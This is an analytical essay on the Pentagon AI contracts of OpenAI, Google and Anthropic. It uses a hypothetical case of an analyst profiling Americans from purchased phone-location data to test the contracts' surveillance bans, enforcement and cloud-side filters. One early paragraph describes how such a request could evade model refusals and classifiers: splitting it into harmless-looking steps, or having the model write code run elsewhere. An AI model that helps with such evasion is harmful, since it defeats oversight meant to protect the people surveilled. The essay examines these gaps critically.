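Suppose an analyst at a military command has a file of phone locations that the department bought from a data broker. It contains device numbers, coordinates and times, but no names. She asks a model to find the phones that regularly appear near a naval base, work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and write a profile of each one. Most of the owners are Americans.

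Buying the data is lawful. Samir Jain of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology said the law doesn't currently restrict using AI to analyse such data in bulk either (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

OpenAI's original wording would probably have allowed the request. It ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring", and lawyers for the department could have argued that the department's own rules constrain the analyst.

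The March wording is much stronger. It rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information, which describes this request almost exactly. But the amendment bans only "intentional" domestic surveillance. If the analyst is looking for foreign spies near the base, her lawyers could argue that the profiles of Americans are an unintended by-product. Those lawyers would be the first to decide whether the request is allowed, and OpenAI might never hear about it.

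OpenAI could still stop her if the model refused, a classifier blocked the request, or one of its cleared staff noticed, but none of these is certain to work. A list of device numbers doesn't show anyone's nationality. She could split the job into steps that each look harmless, or ask the model to write a program that she then runs on another computer, which would leave OpenAI's filters with only ordinary code to check and none of the data.

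If OpenAI found out later, it could claim a breach and, by its own account, end the contract. Ending the contract would not delete the profiles, and the people profiled would probably never know. Some profiles would be wrong, since a delivery driver who parks by the base twice a day can look like a spy. Wolfie Christl, quoted in Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), warns that errors and bias in opaque AI systems can magnify the harm of warrantless surveillance.

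Google's contract restricts the analyst less. The department decides whether her purpose is lawful, and Google has no veto. Google's surveillance clause ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control", which may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, a supervisor's approval might be enough oversight. If Gemini's filters blocked the request, the department could ask Google to adjust them, and Google would have to help. Google would also struggle to claim a breach afterwards, because the department made no firm promise. Google could complain privately or decline to renew the contract.

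Anthropic's exclusion would have banned mass profiling even if it was lawful, but Anthropic had no way to see the request.

The result under OpenAI's contract also depends on where the analyst works. OpenAI says the department affirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the model without a new agreement. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the contract includes this assurance. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." The assurance also doesn't cover military commands, which do work that closely resembles intelligence gathering, but under a different part of the law.

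### Enforcing a promise against the Pentagon

Tillipman thinks the main weakness of OpenAI's contract is that the government interprets it. The March clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could either limit the ban on surveillance or just reinforce it. She thinks this wording lets the Pentagon decide what the ban means, and that this helps explain why officials accepted OpenAI's terms after rejecting Anthropic's. Even if OpenAI and the Pentagon agree today about what the Fourth Amendment requires, that agreement would end if government lawyers changed their minds.

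She also thinks the word "intentionally" could negate the prohibition. The parties could fix this by defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or by requiring someone to review any output about an identifiable American, but the published text does neither.

The contract still lets OpenAI sue over a breach, whereas the company could not normally sue over a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights. However, Tillipman expects any such dispute to take months or years, by which time the surveillance would already have happened.

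If a supplier with a standard defense contract stops work in the meantime, it is probably itself in breach, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Officials can also record the stoppage in the performance reports they consult before awarding more work.

OpenAI's agreement is probably not a standard contract. The Pentagon's June 2025 award notice, reproduced by HigherGov, calls the original deal a prototype other transaction agreement, and the February papers amend that deal. OpenAI was therefore free to negotiate a right to suspend service during a dispute, but it has not said whether it got one. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* reports that such agreements are also exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website.

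Integrators such as Palantir make enforcement even harder. In September 2026 Emil Michael said that all work on Palantir's Maven system had moved off Claude months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said officers using Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. So an officer may type a request into Palantir's software and get an answer from OpenAI's model.

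Three agreements could govern that request: OpenAI's with the Pentagon, Palantir's with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's with Palantir. Nobody outside those three organizations knows which one covers ChatGPT in Maven. If the terms differ, an officer who follows Maven's rules could break OpenAI's without knowing it. OpenAI might then have a claim only against Palantir, which has a large business to protect and little reason to cut off its own customer.

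### What cloud deployment can control

OpenAI replies that critics pay too much attention to the wording. It runs the model on cloud servers and can update the classifiers whenever it likes, so it says it can check for itself whether anyone has crossed its red lines. It also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model aboard the weapon, which its contract does not allow. A DeepMind researcher partly supported this, telling Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone.

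This is a good argument about drones, but much of the work that leads to a strike is done at networked computers. A model in a data centre can rank targets, match them with weapons and draft the order. The drone swarm contest was for similar software, which turns a commander's words into instructions for weapons elsewhere.

OpenAI's filters may also be unable to check whether a person is really in control. They can process the list of targets Maven sends, but they have no record of whether the officer spent ten minutes on each one or approved them all at once. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator with less than five seconds may just approve whatever the system proposes. A cloud provider can't enforce even that rule unless the military sends back data on what its officers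 do.

The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters, so it is also unclear what happens if they block a lawful use. In Washington Technology, Tillipman called this an odd result, since the Pentagon had objected to a private company constraining the military and then signed a deal that appears to give another company a good deal of operational control. The unpublished clauses may settle which side prevails.

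In its disputed draft, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". Biddle found a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the version containing those words. OpenAI denies ever agreeing to them.

### Why the wording changed in March

OpenAI says it added the March wording to clarify a commitment the Pentagon already shared. If the Pentagon never planned to monitor Americans, it gave up little by accepting the change. But this doesn't explain why the clause was missing on Friday and ready by Monday.

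Public criticism explains the timing better. Critics had spent the weekend asking about purchased data, which the new clause specifically mentions. The customer boycott and the staff letter backing Anthropic added to the pressure. Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

Anthropic's refusal made that criticism possible. Amodei had explained publicly on 26 February why purchased data was dangerous, so critics could compare OpenAI's contract with the terms he had demanded. The refusal may also have improved OpenAI's bargaining position. The Pentagon had just banned the company whose model it relied on for classified work, and losing the replacement within a week would have been embarrassing. In the game described earlier, L (the value to the Pentagon of keeping OpenAI) was unusually high that weekend.

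Altman still had to approach Michael to ask for the change. But he had negotiated with the same officials a few days earlier without getting the clause. Most likely, the backlash made him go back, and Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon a reason to agree. The qualifier "intentionally" probably also made the concession easier to make.

Google's contract can be roughly compared with OpenAI's. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, but two months later Google accepted weaker ones. Nolan reports that Google's deal attracted much less attention, even inside the company. This suggests that public pressure mattered in OpenAI's case. However, by April the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so it needed Google less than it had needed OpenAI.

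Google may not have tried very hard for better terms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and Turner says it went no further before Google signed. Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would create a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, and limit any delay it caused to ten days. These demands were modest, though the Pentagon might still have refused them.

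Employees kept protesting after the deal. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an October BBC report that several people had recently resigned from DeepMind or were preparing to leave. There is no public sign that Google has renegotiated.

### The record since

No public report appears to describe OpenAI's safety stack or cleared staff stopping a military use. A spokesman told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross the company's red lines, but gave no example. The filters may have blocked some requests, or analysts may have avoided making them. Either would probably be classified.

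OpenAI's engineers are a less independent check than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. The February amendment lets the company post them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help government staff install and use the system. An engineer there is well placed to notice misuse, but also has the job of helping the people who would be responsible for it use the product. The published terms do not give the engineer power to halt an operation.

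When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's cloud deployment should make it better able to answer such a question about ChatGPT, at least privately. If the Pentagon allowed it, OpenAI could also publish a yearly count of the military requests its filters blocked. That count would reveal little about any particular operation.
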